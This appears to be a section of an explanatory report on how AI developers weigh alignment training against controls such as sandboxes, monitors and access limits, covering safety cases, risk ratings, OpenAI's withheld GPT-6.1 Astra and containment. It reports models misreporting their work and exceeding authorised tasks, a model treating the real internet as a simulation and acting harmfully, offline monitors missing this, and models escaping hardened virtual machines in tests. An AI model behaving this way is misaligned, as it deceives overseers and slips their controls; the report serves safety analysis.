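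Even complete budgets could be misread, because the share of staff working on controls can fall while their number grows. Suppose a developer has 300 people working on safe behaviour and 100 on controls, and a year later it has 600 and 150. The controls team has grown by half, but its share has fallen from 25% to 20%. Whether 150 people are enough depends on how many agents the developer runs and what those agents can access. A useful record would therefore list the staff and computing used for both kinds of work each year, along with the number of agents and their access.

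Counting research papers would be a poor way to measure how a developer divides its effort between training and controls. A developer has good reason to publish an experiment on deception and to keep its firewall rules private, so it could appear to neglect controls even while spending heavily on them.

### Safety cases

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, could make a developer state how much it relies on training and how much on controls. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries already used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings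 behaviour that is hard to predict.

OpenAI's proposal for safer model training covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls alignment training the first line of defence. The company says developers should remove opportunities to cheat from training tasks and penalise models that exploit any they miss. For containment, it says developers should have partly trained models attack the sandbox and every service the models could access, so that staff can close any gaps. For monitoring, it recommends records that agents can't alter and alerts that automatically pause a run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how companies later use the model.

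Training is the "first line of defence" in the sense that it comes first in time, because it affects whether the model attempts anything harmful. The phrase doesn't rank training above sandboxes, so it doesn't conflict with the York engineers' ranking, which places training fourth of five based on how well engineers can verify each control.

A safety case requires more than a list of good practices. In a safety case for the coding agent, the author might claim that the company will lose no more than one customer record a year. The author would then need evidence of how often each layer fails and evidence that the layers fail independently.

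It is hard to show that monitors fail independently of the model they watch, as Anthropic found when it tested its newer monitors on its own incidents. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic reports that its offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed this because they accepted the same reasoning. Its live monitors, which can block actions, did catch the behaviour, so a safety case has to specify which kind of monitor it relies on.

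OpenAI may face a similar problem. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models that may have the same blind spots.

### Risk ratings

Anthropic's published risk ratings take into account safeguards as well as the model's trained behaviour. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 calls the risk that the model's own actions contribute to a catastrophe "very low but not negligible", and it covers monitoring and the security of the model's weights. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 says catastrophic risks from the model's deployment remain low "given our current mitigations".

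A company that runs a model with fewer safeguards than Anthropic does would need a rating of the model's behaviour separate from the overall rating, which also reflects the controls. Suppose one model attempts something harmful 100 times a year behind controls that stop 99 of the attempts, while another attempts it once a year with no controls. Each causes one harmful act a year, so both would deserve the same overall rating. Without its controls, the first model would cause 100 harmful acts a year, but the company couldn't tell from the overall rating which of the two models it had bought.

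Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its assessment of alignment risk partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already rated very low. Opus 5 isn't more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. The comparison saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

The card came out on 24 July, one day after Anthropic began the review of test transcripts that revealed the incidents. Anthropic says its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. When it later recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully about 30% of the time, against about 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate outside simulation might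 be much lower. But a favourable overall rating evidently doesn't rule out bad behaviour in a particular kind of task.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The Next Web notes that the report with this change covers the period up to 15 July, before the transcript review began.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

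OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra planned for October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says the model gave up less often on hard tasks than its predecessor, but that this did not make up for its other failings.

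OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it could have put existing controls around it, including Codex's sandbox, Auto-review and the monitoring it uses for GPT-6 Astra. So in this case it did not treat its controls as an adequate replacement for good trained behaviour.

The model's failings help explain why. Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent to delete 30 test accounts, and it deletes 40 but reports 30. The sandbox and the access limit wouldn't prevent this, because the agent needs to be able to delete accounts to do the job. A monitor might notice the extra ten deletions, but the engineer has no reason to check because they rely on the report. Tighter limits could prevent the error only by removing the independence OpenAI designed the model to have.

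OpenAI had treated dangerous skills differently a few weeks earlier, when it released GPT-6 Astra but limited who could use its strongest cyber functions. Access limits work fairly well against misuse by outsiders, but they don't make a model report honestly to its authorized users.

This is only one decision, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for it. The company was already under public scrutiny over its agents and had just paused some of its training. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added two other models to its line-up the week before and planned more, so holding one back was probably a smaller loss than it would have been otherwise. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety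 evaluations, which the original news report did not name. Outsiders therefore can't tell how bad a model has to be before OpenAI holds it back.

### What official documents ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, developers who follow it must take both safety and security measures. Its examples of safety measures include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving people access in stages. The security measures protect the model's weights from theft. The code does not rank training above or below controls, so a developer can choose its own mix as long as it can justify the remaining risk.

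The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, summarises evidence and sets no requirements. It supports using several layers of protection because any single safeguard can fail.

OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU code and a California law on frontier AI. OpenAI's own rules are more specific about when safeguards are required than about which ones to use. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the High capability level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

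### Using containment to run a less trusted model

Developers also substitute controls for training, using strong containment to run a model whose behaviour they don't yet trust. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains wider access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Developers therefore have little choice but to rely on containment early on.

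The company with the coding agent could likewise restrict a new model to made-up records for its first month, so that no customer would lose anything if it behaved badly. Anthropic similarly designed the virtual machine around Claude Cowork on the assumption that Claude might at some point act in a misaligned way.

The method works only if the boundary holds, and the boundary around OpenAI's July tests failed. OpenAI has since moved frontier training offline and had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Finding these weaknesses in tests is much better than finding them through an incident, but they show how hard it is to build a boundary that can make up for poor behaviour in a model with strong hacking skills.

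Strong containment could also lead a developer to neglect other safeguards. Anthropic says a company can relax its oversight behind a tight perimeter, but if it does, fewer people will be watching when the perimeter fails. A developer might put off safety training because its sandbox keeps an unreliable model harmless, but it would still have to do that training before customers could use the model on their own files and databases.
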